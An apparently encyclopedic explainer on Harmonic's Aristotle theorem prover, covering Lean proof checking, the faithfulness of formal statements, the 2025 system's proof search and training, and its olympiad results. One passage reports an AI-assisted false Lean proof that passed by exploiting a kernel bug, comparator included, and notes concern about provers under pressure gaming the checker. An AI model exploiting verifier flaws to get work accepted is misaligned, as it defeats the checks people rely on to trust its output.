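# Aristotle Agent, the AI system Harmonic launched in March 2026 as the "world's first autonomous mathematician"

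## Machine-checked proofs and the company behind Aristotle

Aristotle Agent is an AI system that proves mathematical theorems. The company Harmonic released it on 17 March 2026 as the "world's first autonomous mathematician". A user types a problem in plain English, and the system works without help for up to 24 hours to produce a proof that a computer can check. *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev touts autonomous mathematician as Harmonic unveils Aristotle Agent*, a news report on the launch, led with Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev, who is also chief executive of the trading company Robinhood. Tenev wrote on X that the system was "free (for now)!"

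### Proofs on paper and proofs in Lean

Mathematicians write proofs for one another, in ordinary language and symbols, and leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* says they skip obvious lines constantly, and for good reason. A proof counts as correct once enough competent people have read it and found no gap. Tenev, who studied for a doctorate in mathematics in the late 2000s, gave Fermat's Last Theorem as an example in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He said it became a theorem when a group of experts had gone through the proof and agreed that it was complete. This method is slow, and an author without connections may struggle to find readers.

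Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which the statement and the proof are both code, and in which a proof counts only if a computer can check every step. Take the fact that a whole number times an even number is even, which the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* uses as an early example. In the current version of the language, the statement looks like this:

```
theorem product_is_even (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
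  sorry
```

Here `m` and `n` are natural numbers, `h` names the assumption that `n` is even, and the claim comes after the last single colon. The proof should follow the word `by`, where there is so far only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so an author can sketch an argument and fill in the parts later. But `sorry` closes any goal, true or false, so a file that contains it is unfinished. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), a beginner's walk-through, uses it to "prove" that 2 = 3.

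To finish the proof, the author replaces `sorry` with tactics, commands that each carry out one step:

```
theorem product_is_even (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use m * k
  rw [hk, mul_add]
```

In Lean, "n is even" means that n = k + k for some number k. The first tactic unpacks the assumption into such a `k`, together with the fact `hk` that n = k + k. The goal is still to show that m × n is even, so the author has to name a number that gives m × n when added to itself. The second tactic proposes m × k, and the goal turns into an equation:

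m × n = m × k + m × k

The third tactic rewrites the left side twice. First `hk` turns n into k + k. Then the distributive law, called `mul_add` in the library, turns m × (k + k) into m × k + m × k. Both sides are now identical and no goal remains.

Most of this is routine. The exception is `use m * k`, where the author has to choose the number, and a wrong choice would leave an equation that nobody can prove. Automatic proving is difficult because hard theorems require many such choices.

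*Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's own tutorial, describes tactics as instructions for building a "proof term", an expression that represents the proof itself. The kernel, a small core program, then checks that term and either accepts or rejects it. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's other co-founder, explained this to The Cognitive Revolution with a chess analogy. The theorem is the claim that play can get from one position to another, the proof is the list of moves, and the kernel checks each move against the rule book. The source of a proof therefore matters little in Lean, since an illegal step fails even if a careless student or an unreliable language model wrote the tactics.

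The example is short because much of the work was already in Mathlib, the large shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists more than 220,000 theorems and 107,000 definitions from 588 contributors. An author can apply any of those theorems as a single step, much as a programmer calls a function from a library. When the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked Aristotle to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it answered with a reference to a Mathlib theorem that already covered it. The definitions are just as useful, because nobody could state a theorem about prime numbers or compact sets without agreed definitions of them. If a problem needs concepts that Mathlib lacks, the author, human or machine, has to build them before starting the proof.

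### What the kernel's verdict covers

A proof that passes the kernel shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, the assumptions Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, two are technical and the third is a form of the axiom of choice, which Achim glossed as the principle that you can pick an element from any non-empty set. Authors can add their own axioms, but proofs that rely on a bad one can't be trusted. Overreacted, for example, adds the axiom 2 = 3 and proves, with no error message, that 2 + 2 = 6.

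The command `#print axioms` guards against this by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends. It also exposes a hidden `sorry`, which it lists as the axiom `sorryAx`. This helps when a theorem looks finished in the editor but relies on a lemma, perhaps in another file, that is still a placeholder. In July 2025 the command still listed `sorryAx` for the community's formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a complete proof from September 2026, which a team of AI agents wrote in a little under two weeks and which uses only the three standard axioms.

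Lean's developers recommend stricter checks when a proof's author might cheat. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of The Lean Language Reference, they call code "malicious" if it sets out to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and they put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that class. They provide a tool called comparator for these cases. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and the tool checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. It can also check the proof with several independently written kernels. Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that its Fermat proof had the same statement as Mathlib's.

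Even this can fail. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about a simple number sequence. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, but it was wrong because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of "False", from which any statement follows. The developers say they pushed a fix an hour after the report, in an account skybrian quotes on a discussion forum in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release note, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the exploit worked even through comparator. One of the independent checkers did not share the bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

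For ordinary mathematics, this should probably lower trust in a checked proof only a little. A false proof has to trigger the exact flaw in the kernel, and an honest attempt is unlikely to do that by accident. A system under strong pressure to get proofs accepted is more worrying, which seems to be why the developers are cautious about AI.

The larger gap lies outside the kernel. Lean does not check whether a formal statement is faithful, that is, whether it means what the original problem meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Here are two candidate statements:

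```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ p.Prime
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → p.Prime
```

The upper line faithfully expresses that for every n there is a number p that is larger than n *and* prime. The lower line differs by one symbol and means that for every n there is a number p such that *if* p is larger than n, then p is prime. Choosing p = 0 makes this true, because zero is never larger than n, and in logic an "if … then" claim with a false "if" part counts as true. The kernel would accept the proof and the list of axioms would be clean, even though the theorem would have nothing to do with primes.

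Such mistakes are easy to make in real mathematics. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the requirement that the set be non-empty, so it is false. Another swaps the order of "there exists" and "for all", so it states only that for each point, some point has a value at least as high. This is trivially true because every point matches itself. The trivial version is more harmful than the false one, because a prover will fail on the false one and someone may ask why. Once proved, the trivial version can enter a library, where later authors may cite it as a deep result.

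*Beyond Compilation* (2026) provides some evidence on how often machines get this wrong. It tested its own AI agent and several other systems on autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical statements into Lean. Of the agent's statements, 87.2% compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed, but only 57.7% also passed the test for faithfulness. Every system showed such a gap, from 1.3 percentage points up to the agent's 29.5. The exact figures depend on how one judges faithfulness, and no mechanical test settles every case, but the judging alone is unlikely to explain a gap in every system.

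A reader of a Lean proof can skip the proof but still has to read the statement and any unfamiliar definitions in it. This usually saves a lot of reading. Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines to state in Lean, while its proof on paper runs to more than a hundred pages. The benefit is smaller when the user cannot read Lean and the machine also wrote the statement, as happens with plain-English input. The wording of a problem can also matter before any translation begins. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) notes that the result Harmonic announced in late 2025 on Erdős problem 124 was a proof of a variant.

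### Harmonic

Tenev and Achim founded Harmonic in 2023. Achim, the chief executive, was previously a co-founder and chief technology officer of Helm.ai and a doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford, according to Stony Brook University's *The Future of Formal Mathematics is Here*. Tenev is executive chairman and still runs Robinhood. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the timing owed much to the release, around when the company started, of Lean 4, the first version he considered fit for serious use, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which was already good at pulling together known results.

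The company's stated aim is "mathematical superintelligence". Tenev uses the term for a method, combining formal verification with artificial intelligence, rather than for a level of ability. The broader thesis, which Achim put as "mathematics is reasoning", is that people understand the world by breaking explanations into small steps that others can check, so a machine that excels at this in mathematics should be useful well beyond it. Harmonic's founding statement names aerospace, chip design and healthcare among the industries that need the reliability of checked reasoning.

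The founding statement also contains the argument behind the company's marketing. Language models hallucinate, producing false statements in the same assured tone as true ones, so users cannot easily tell them apart. But a model that reasons in a formal language will give output "guaranteed to be correct", because a computer checks it. By July 2025 Harmonic was advertising Aristotle as "hallucination-free", and that November it announced that its model "eliminates hallucinations".

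The argument is sound for the proof itself, barring kernel bugs, even though the language models inside Aristotle are unreliable. Achim said the part that reasons informally "makes enormous quantities of mistakes", but the kernel rejects the bad steps, so a finished proof is valid.

But the kernel doesn't check whether a user's question was translated correctly into Lean, or whether the English comments Aristotle writes alongside its code are accurate. Tenev acknowledged the first limit in the same interview. He said a proof that passes the check needs no human reviewer, provided the kernel has no bug and the author has set up the statement properly. On those conditions, "eliminates" is fair for a user who supplies the Lean statement and understands it, but too strong for someone who types a question in English and trusts the result. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into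 software, chip design verification*, a Reuters story from October 2026, more modestly described the system as "aimed at reducing hallucinations".

Investors have put $295 million into Harmonic over three rounds. Sequoia Capital led the first, of $75 million, in September 2024. Kleiner Perkins led a $100 million round in July 2025 at a valuation of nearly $900 million, and Ribbit Capital led a $120 million round in November 2025 that valued the company at $1.45 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia joined the last round through its venture arm in January 2026. Harmonic then had fewer than 30 employees. It told Axios that it planned to grow to between 50 and 75 and spend much of the money on computing power (*Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic*).

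## How the 2025 version of Aristotle finds a proof

*Aristotle* (2025), a technical report Harmonic published that October, describes the design of the version that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic has not described any later version, including Aristotle Agent, in as much detail.

Harmonic has disclosed little about what has changed since the 2025 version. In February 2026, a month before the launch, Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that Aristotle "now looks quite different" from the olympiad system because the company had consolidated and improved many parts of it, but he didn't say which. A product page, Harmonic's *The AI agent that proves software correct*, calls the system "Fully Agentic" and says it can start from a problem in English or edit files inside an existing Lean project. The command-line tool in Harmonic's *Aristotle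 SDK* accepts requests such as filling every `sorry` in a project or formalizing a whole paper. These descriptions cover what users can ask for, and the best clue to the internals is a later product page, Harmonic's *Aristotle*. In October 2026 it still described a search for the proof "one step at a time" that tries another approach whenever Lean rejects a step, so the core of the 2025 design has probably survived, at least in outline.

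*LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper about a rival system, includes a test of the newer version of Aristotle. Researchers gave it a mathematics paper on a problem of Erdős and Graham, together with the theorems to prove. It worked through seven turns over 40 hours and returned 751 lines of Lean with two `sorry` placeholders, plus a report in which it described the two missing arguments as beyond what it could automate. Harmonic's 2025 paper mentions no such sessions or reports, but it does describe a loop that keeps the lemmas already proved and retries the rest.

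The 2025 system has three parts. A proof search takes a Lean file and tries to replace each `sorry` in it with a proof. A lemma pipeline, wrapped around the search, breaks a hard theorem into smaller ones. A separate program handles plane geometry.

### The proof search

The search moves between states by taking actions. A state records the goal left to prove and the variables and assumptions available for proving it. An action is a piece of Lean code with one or more tactics, and it may include comments in English. In the earlier proof about even numbers, each of the three tactics is an action that leads to a new state, and the last of these states has no goal left.

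Lean determines what each action does. Aristotle sends the state and the action to a small program called a REPL, which runs the tactic and returns either the resulting state or an error, so the search cannot continue from an illegal step. Harmonic runs this program on many machines without graphics chips. Each request contains everything needed to rebuild the state, so any machine can handle any request, and the company can add or remove machines as demand changes.

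For the olympiad, Harmonic used a large language model with more than 200 billion parameters in two roles. As the "policy", it read a state and proposed actions. As the "value function", it estimated how promising a state was. Both roles used the same prompt, apart from a marker for the task.

Aristotle samples some actions from the model and draws more as the search continues, a technique known as progressive widening. It does this because the pieces of Lean code that might help with a theorem can't all be listed, unlike the legal moves in a chess position. The prompt includes the actions that led to the current state, although Lean's response depends only on the state. Harmonic's researchers found that including this history made the model less likely to repeat itself and let it follow a few coherent strategies instead of branching at every step.

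The model also reasons in ordinary language before it acts, in a hidden chain of thought whose permitted length varies with the goal. It then writes Lean code with comments. The hidden text is not available at later steps, but the comments are, so they serve as notes for the rest of the proof. Harmonic had to enforce the comments early in training. Later the model wrote them everywhere without being required to, which the researchers take as evidence that the comments help it find proofs.

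#### From a tree to a graph

Aristotle decides where to look next using a method that builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaZero used to play chess and Go. Each round starts at the theorem and follows promising actions down to a state that the search has not yet explored. The model proposes actions there and estimates the state's value, and the search passes that value back up the path to update its estimates for the earlier choices.

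Different sequences of proof steps often lead to the same state. For example, a proof that unpacks two assumptions can start with either one and end up with the same facts and the same goal. A plain tree would hold two copies of that state, and the search might do the same work twice. Aristotle merges states if their goals, assumptions and variable names all match. It also merges actions that have the same effect, even if their code differs. This turns the tree into a graph, in which several paths can meet, and the method becomes Monte Carlo Graph Search.

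Merging states could in theory slow the search. In a tree, the work per round grows at worst with the length of the longest path, while in a graph it can grow with the total number of states. The researchers saw no slowdown in practice, presumably because running a huge language model takes far more computation than the bookkeeping.

#### One way to succeed, several things to prove

A state can have many possible actions, but only one has to succeed for the state to be proved. For example, a theorem proved by induction doesn't also need a proof by contradiction. Computer scientists call this an OR condition.

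An action, on the other hand, can produce several sub-goals. It has an AND condition, meaning it succeeds only if every sub-goal is proved. For example, if the goal is to show that n × (n + 1) is even and the action is to treat even n and odd n separately, both cases must be proved.

Aristotle normally turns each sub-goal into its own state so that it can work on them independently. But it keeps sub-goals together in a single state if they share a metavariable, a blank that Lean has left to be filled in later. For instance, one sub-goal might require an unknown number to be larger than 10, while another requires the same number to be prime. Solving them separately could produce 12 for the first and 7 for the second.

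The alternation of OR and AND resembles a two-player game. The prover chooses an action, and an opponent then chooses which of the resulting sub-goals the prover has to prove. A sensible opponent picks the hardest, so the prover should judge an action by its hardest sub-goal, as a chess player judges a move by the best reply to it.

Aristotle picks the action that looks most promising, then tries the hardest of the resulting sub-goals first. The action works only if every sub-goal is proved, so this order avoids wasting effort on the easy ones when the hardest can't be proved.

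#### The selection rule

To find the most promising action, the search has to balance actions that have gone well against actions it has barely tried. Harmonic uses an unpublished variant of a formula called PUCT, short for Predictor Upper Confidence bound applied to Trees. The standard version gives each action a score, and the search takes the action with the highest one:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

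- s is the current state, and a is one of the actions available there.
- Q(s, a) is the average value that the search has found so far after taking a. In the example below it runs from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (proved).
- P(s, a) is the prior, the share of the policy's preference that a receives before any searching.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already taken a from s, and N(s) is the total for all actions at s.
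- c is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

The second part of the formula is a bonus for exploration. It is large for an action that the policy gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries that action and slowly grows while the search tries others, so the search can return to it later.

Two features of Harmonic's variant are public. The first is that Aristotle estimates the prior by counting. If the model proposes ten actions and four of them have the same effect, those four are treated as one action with a prior of 0.4. Counting avoids penalizing a step that can be written in many ways. If the prior were instead the probability that the model assigns to an action's exact text, each way of writing that step would receive only a small part of the total.

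The other feature is the rule for choosing sub-goals. To choose an action, the search adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and takes the highest result, whereas to choose a sub-goal, it subtracts a margin and takes the lowest.

Consider a small example with invented numbers. The theorem is a claim about all natural numbers, and the model has proposed two actions. The first is induction, which requires proving the claim for n = 0 and proving that if it holds for any n, it also holds for n + 1. The second is to prove the claim separately for even and odd n. Let c = 1, and for simplicity let Q be the current estimate for an action's weakest sub-goal instead of an average over past visits. The search has made nine visits so far, so √N(s) = 3.

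| Action | Estimates for its sub-goals | Q | P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | n = 0: 0.9; n to n + 1: 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 × 3 / 6 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Even and odd | even: 0.6; odd: 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 × 3 / 5 = 0.24 | 0.74 |

The policy prefers induction, but the search chooses the split into even and odd because induction has one sub-goal that is nearly certain to succeed and one that will probably fail, and the proof needs both. Averaging would hide this difference, since both pairs of sub-goals average 0.55.

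Next the search picks the sub-goal with the lowest lower bound. With a margin of 0.1 for each, the bounds are 0.5 for the even case and 0.4 for the odd case, so it works on the odd case. If it had explored the even case very little, the margin for that case might have been 0.3, which would have lowered its bound to 0.3 and sent the search there first.

Suppose the estimate for the odd case falls to 0.1. After this tenth visit, the split scores 0.1 + 0.4 × √10 / 6, or about 0.31, while induction scores 0.2 + 0.6 × √10 / 6, or about 0.52. The search switches to induction and starts with the step from n to n + 1. If it proves that step, the estimate for the step rises to 1 and the Q for induction rises to 0.9, with only the easy case n = 0 left to prove.

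#### Disproving a statement

Some goals are false, and a search that could only look for proofs would waste all its time on them. For each state with a single goal, Aristotle therefore adds the option of proving the goal's negation. For example, the negation of the claim that x² ≥ x for every real number x is that some x has x² < x, which the search can prove by proposing x = 1/2. The search divides its time between the goal and its negation.

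Disproving a sub-goal, however deep in the proof, rules out the action that produced it, because the AND condition requires all of an action's sub-goals to be proved. The search can then drop that branch. If the search disproves the theorem itself, the user gets a counterexample.

Aristotle disproved four exercises when Harmonic tried it on a few chapters of mathematician Terence Tao's Lean version of an analysis textbook. One asked for a proof that 3 is not an isolated point of the set containing 3 and all numbers strictly between 1 and 2, but 3 is isolated because no other member lies within 1/2 of it. Another used "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to", which turned the claim into 0 < 0 at one point. Tao's book now has corrected versions.

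Later users found many false statements with this feature. Harmonic's Vikram Shanker reported in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (2025) that Aristotle proved 160 statements and found counterexamples to 23 on VERINA, a benchmark for proving programs correct. Vasily Ilin, who used several AI systems together on a formalization project, credits Aristotle with proving 111 lemmas and catching 28 false conjectures. In both cases, more than one in ten of the statements it settled were false. A counterexample can also expose the kind of translation error discussed earlier, if the mistranslated statement is false.

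Once the search finds a complete proof, Aristotle tidies the code and looks for steps it can skip. It then writes the proof as a self-contained Lean file and runs it through Lean to check for kernel errors and list the axioms used. Harmonic counts a problem as solved only if the proof has no gaps and no unsound axioms such as `sorryAx`.

### The lemma pipeline

Harmonic's researchers report that the search can prove many hard university and olympiad problems on its own. For the hardest theorems, they add an outer loop that uses informal reasoning to plan the proof. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that this is context management, because the search can then work on one small step, or lemma, without keeping track of the whole argument. The lemmas are still substantial, and he compared them to challenging maths problems rather than facts like 2² = 4.

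Take the theorem that n × (n + 1) × (n + 2) is always divisible by 6. This is much too easy to need the pipeline, but it shows the order of events:

1. The model writes an informal proof. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, and one of any three is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by both 2 and 3, and therefore by 6.
2. It rearranges the proof into a sequence of lemmas that build on one another, each with a very short proof.
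3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean, leaving out their proofs.
4. Lean checks whether the statements are well-formed, and the model corrects those that produce errors.

Within each step the model gets several chances to review and edit its own output. The result might look like this:

```
lemma by_two (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

lemma by_three (n : ℕ) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
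  sorry

theorem by_six (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides". The search attempts the lemmas before the theorem, and it can use any lemma from the file as a known fact in later proofs.

Mistakes are common at every stage. Suppose the model leaves out the brackets and writes `n * n + 1 * n + 2` in both lemmas. Lean accepts this because it is a valid expression for n² + n + 2. The lemma about 3 is now false, since the expression equals 2 when n = 0 and 2 is not divisible by 3, and the search can disprove it. The lemma about 2 is still true, because n² + n + 2 is always even. The search may well prove it, but the result won't help prove the theorem.

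Either way, the system loses only time, because the theorem's statement has not changed. The pipeline can therefore tolerate errors in translating lemmas, but not in translating the theorem itself. For the olympiad, Harmonic's staff wrote the Lean statements of the problems by hand, and Aristotle formalized all the lemmas. When a problem asked for an unknown value, a language model with simple programming tools first produced candidate answers for Aristotle to prove.

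If the theorem is still unproved after a first attempt, Aristotle marks each lemma as proved or unproved and gives the annotated list back to the model. The model keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones, which go through the same translation and correction. It is instructed to consider whether the strategy is wrong and needs a different argument, or is sound but has steps too large for the search. If `by_three` had failed because its steps were too large, the model might add a lemma that every number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and then treat those cases separately. The loop can repeat many times.

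Olympiad Problem 4, about a sequence of numbers built from their divisors, shows how a flawed informal proof can still be useful. The proof used "decreasing" in three senses: always falling, never rising, and falling at some point. It also included the contradictory claim that a strictly decreasing sequence of positive integers must eventually become constant. During formalization, Aristotle kept the main ideas and repaired the logic. A human marker might have missed the confusion or put it down to loose wording, but Lean requires every claim to have a definite meaning.

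The pipeline can also introduce concepts that the problem never mentions, which is how mathematicians often make progress. For Problem 3, which asked about functions f that obey a divisibility rule, Aristotle defined the set of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1 and built several lemmas on it.

Harmonic used a lot of computing power on the olympiad. It used the very large model, ran many copies of the pipeline in parallel to sample different informal proofs, and let individual copies go through several rounds of revision. The paper doesn't report results with any one of these removed, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

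### Training on its own proofs

Harmonic took a language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further by expert iteration. The model guides a search that finds proofs the model could not have written directly, and it then trains on those proofs. The improved model guides a better search, which finds harder proofs, and the cycle repeats. Lean makes this practical because it checks the proofs, so no human has to.

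The process needs a great many statements to prove. Harmonic combined public collections with its own. There were too many statements to formalize by hand, so it built a system to translate them into Lean, assess the results and correct them. If a problem came with a human proof, another model checked whether the Lean proof followed it and discarded any Lean proof that did not.

The policy trains on the successful proofs, except trivial ones. Aristotle also creates extra training examples from each successful proof by treating a sub-goal it proved along the way as the main theorem. The value function trains on proved states from these proofs and on nearby states that the search either disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. Some of the unproved states may be true but too hard, so the value function learns what the system can currently prove, which is only a rough guide to what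 is true.

Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that training aims to reduce the amount of computing future proofs need. Early on, a model can solve many easy problems by brute force, but if it learns to rely on this, it will struggle with harder ones later. So training has to discourage brute force while favouring the more efficient of two thoughtful proofs. Achim said Harmonic's researchers balance these aims by intuition, and that the company had never asked mathematicians to rate proofs for elegance.

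Aristotle can keep training while it works on a new problem, a method called test-time training. It first makes a number of attempts at the theorem and its lemmas. If the theorem remains unproved, the model trains on the records of those attempts and tries again with its updated parameters. This training can make the model better at that kind of problem even if the first attempts all failed. Aristotle can repeat the process until it proves the theorem or the budget runs out.

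Harmonic's researchers say this solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of searching. The model could also apply lessons from one proof plan to another, because lemmas from all the plans went into the same training. They found the training especially valuable for new or rare definitions. If Lean has only a few basic facts about a concept, the model has to chain many small commands together to use it, and it learns which chains work by training on early attempts. The paper gives no figures for these gains.

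### Yuclid, the geometry solver

Aristotle handles plane geometry outside Lean, using an approach based on DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Its engine, Yuclid, works forward from the facts in a diagram. One part of Yuclid applies geometric rules to known facts to derive new ones. The other treats relations between angles, lengths and ratios as equations and solves them by elimination. Achim called the geometry system "really a grinder", since it draws every conclusion it can and involves little pattern recognition.

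Most of Harmonic's work on Yuclid went into speed. Before trying to prove anything, the engine measures a numerical drawing of the diagram and keeps only the rules that hold there, so it doesn't try to prove two lengths equal if they differ in the drawing. Yuclid also stores partly solved equations to resume later. The researchers report that it runs up to 500 times as fast as the original AlphaGeometry. On a standard set of 30 olympiad problems with ready-made drawings, it solved 17 and ran out of deductions on the rest in about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core. Harmonic has released the code for anyone to use.

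This speed matters because many geometry problems need an extra point or line that the problem does not mention. This kind of system has to propose many additions and rerun the engine for each one.

### Writing whole proofs instead

Aristotle searches for a proof step by step. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, describes a system that instead writes an entire Lean proof, sends it to Lean, reads the error messages and writes a new version. The new version may correct only the syntax or change the whole argument. This system also proved five of the six olympiad problems that year.

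When Lean rejects a tactic, Aristotle loses only that step and continues searching from the state before it. In ByteDance's Seed-Prover, an error near the beginning of a proof can require rewriting everything that depends on it. To limit this rewriting, Seed-Prover states and proves lemmas before the main theorem. Lean can then check each lemma separately, and later attempts can reuse any that pass.

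Repairing proofs is much more efficient than starting over. In its lightest setting, Seed-Prover makes 8 to 16 attempts at a problem and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times, which takes about as much computation as writing 64 to 256 complete proofs. This was enough to prove a problem from the 2022 olympiad that took 8,192 attempts without revision.

For harder problems, a medium setting gives difficult lemmas their own rounds of repair. The heaviest setting works quite differently from Aristotle's pipeline. It begins with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for example that an unknown function is increasing or never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After days, it has proved several thousand facts, and it passes a few hundred of the best to the model for the main proof. Lemmas that were hard to prove rank highly because they have often turned out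 to be crucial.

ByteDance's researchers see this as an advantage over methods that start from an informal proof, which assume that the model can already outline a solution. The criticism partly applies to Aristotle, which also starts from an informal proof. But Aristotle's first outline doesn't have to be right, because later rounds can replace the strategy and Harmonic samples many outlines in parallel. Seed-Prover explores more widely before settling on a strategy, but proves many facts that it never uses.

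The researchers also argue that writing a proof line by line is often too fine-grained for high-level reasoning, and that systems that write whole proofs after a long chain of thought had done substantially better. That was a fair reading of the step-by-step provers they knew, but Aristotle weakens the argument because its model reasons at length before each action, can put several tactics into one action and works from an informal plan. Harmonic's researchers note that the lead on other benchmarks had alternated between the two approaches over the previous two years.

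The amount of computation required does not settle the matter either. *EconProver* (2025), a paper on reducing the computation used in automatic proving, criticizes Seed-Prover because its dozens of revisions require "enormous computational resources." But Aristotle's olympiad run also used a lot of computation, with a model of more than 200 billion parameters, many parallel pipelines and retraining between attempts.

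ByteDance's next system, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), can submit one lemma at a time instead of a whole proof. If Lean accepts the lemma, the system stores it and builds on it without having to write it again. It can also search for relevant theorems and test intermediate steps. It still works in larger units than Aristotle, which checks one tactic or a short run of tactics at a time.

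## From competition problems to open problems, 2024 to February 2026

Harmonic published its first scores in 2024, on MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from school competitions, high-school classes and undergraduate courses, each with a formal statement to prove. In its founding statement, Harmonic reported that Aristotle solved 83% of the problems in its validation set when outside computer algebra systems could handle simple subproblems, and 63% when the whole proof had to be in Lean. Only the lower score supports the company's promise of guaranteed output, because the higher one relies on algebra software that Lean's kernel does not check.

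A month later, Harmonic's *One month in* announced a score of 90%. The post compares this with the earlier 83%, so algebra done outside Lean probably helped again. It gives no figure for Lean alone.

These scores are hard to compare with anyone else's. MiniF2F originally had two equal halves, one for validation and one for testing. Harmonic wanted problems to train on, so it shuffled all 488 and split them into 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for testing. With only 48 test problems, the rise from 83% to 90% amounts to three more problems solved. Harmonic also corrected many of the formal statements, some of which had become trivial or impossible to prove in Lean, and released its revised version.

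*One month in* shows Aristotle at work on a problem from the 2001 olympiad. Whole numbers a > b > c > d > 0 satisfy ac + bd = (b + d + a − c)(b + d − a + c), and the task is to prove that ab + cd is not prime. Harmonic supplied a proof in English along with the Lean statement, so Aristotle only had to translate the argument. The proof supposes that ab + cd is prime and rearranges the equation until it gives

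(ac + bd)(b² + bd + d²) = (ab + cd)(ad + bc)

So ac + bd divides the right-hand side. If ab + cd is prime, then either it divides ac + bd, or ac + bd divides ad + bc. Both are impossible, because ab + cd > ac + bd > ad + bc, and a positive number has no divisor larger than itself. Aristotle translated each step into Lean and kept the English sentences as comments.

### The 2025 olympiad

On 28 July 2025 Harmonic announced that Aristotle had proved five of that year's six olympiad problems, enough for a human contestant to win a gold medal. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* states that the proofs "did not require human checking", since Lean had verified them. Readers still had to compare the hand-written Lean statements with the exam paper, but this takes little work for a few short problems.

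OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold level, with proofs in ordinary language that human judges marked. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, like Aristotle, produced formal proofs. None of the gold-level AI systems solved the sixth problem, which many people considered the hardest. A year earlier, DeepMind's formal systems had reached only silver level. Harmonic had therefore caught up with much larger companies, though with a very large model tuned for contest problems.

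Some of the proofs were unlike those people write. Problem 1 is about lines passing through points in a triangular grid. A typical solution uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but awkward to state in Lean. Harmonic's 2025 paper, *Aristotle*, says the system instead used an algebraic proof involving permutations that leave nothing in its original place. For Problem 5, a game between two players, the system first proved an upper bound with calculus and later replaced that proof with a more direct one.

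Aristotle's informal draft for Problem 4 confused several meanings of "decreasing". In the problem, every term of an infinite sequence has at least three proper divisors (divisors smaller than the number itself), and each term after the first is the sum of the previous term's three largest proper divisors. The task is to find the possible starting values. Starting at 72 gives 36 + 24 + 18 = 78, and 78 gives 39 + 26 + 13 = 78, so the sequence stays at 78. Starting at 45 gives 15 + 9 + 5 = 29, which is prime and so has only one proper divisor, and the sequence ends.

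No odd number can appear in such a sequence. The three largest proper divisors of an odd number are at most a third, a fifth and a seventh of it, so their sum, which is the next term, is smaller than the number. That sum is also odd, so the terms would keep decreasing, which is impossible for an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers.

Aristotle's draft got this step wrong, and the Lean version corrected it. The comments in the final file follow the Lean code, so they also give a corrected explanation in English.

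### Missing theorems and false exercises

During training, Aristotle also proved several theorems that Mathlib lacked. One was Niven's theorem: if an angle is a rational number of degrees and its sine is rational, the sine must be 0, ±1/2 or ±1. Another was the Gauss–Lucas theorem: the zeros of a polynomial's derivative lie within the smallest convex region containing the polynomial's own zeros. A third was that a matrix's eigenvalues are the roots of its characteristic polynomial. Alexander Meiburg, a contributor to Harmonic's paper, submitted Niven's theorem and the eigenvalue result to Mathlib. Aristotle supplied lemmas for two other formalization projects, one in combinatorics and one in quantum information.

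Mathematicians had long known these theorems, so the work added to the library but not to mathematics. It was still closer to what Lean users need than solving contest problems, because anyone can now cite the results in a single step.

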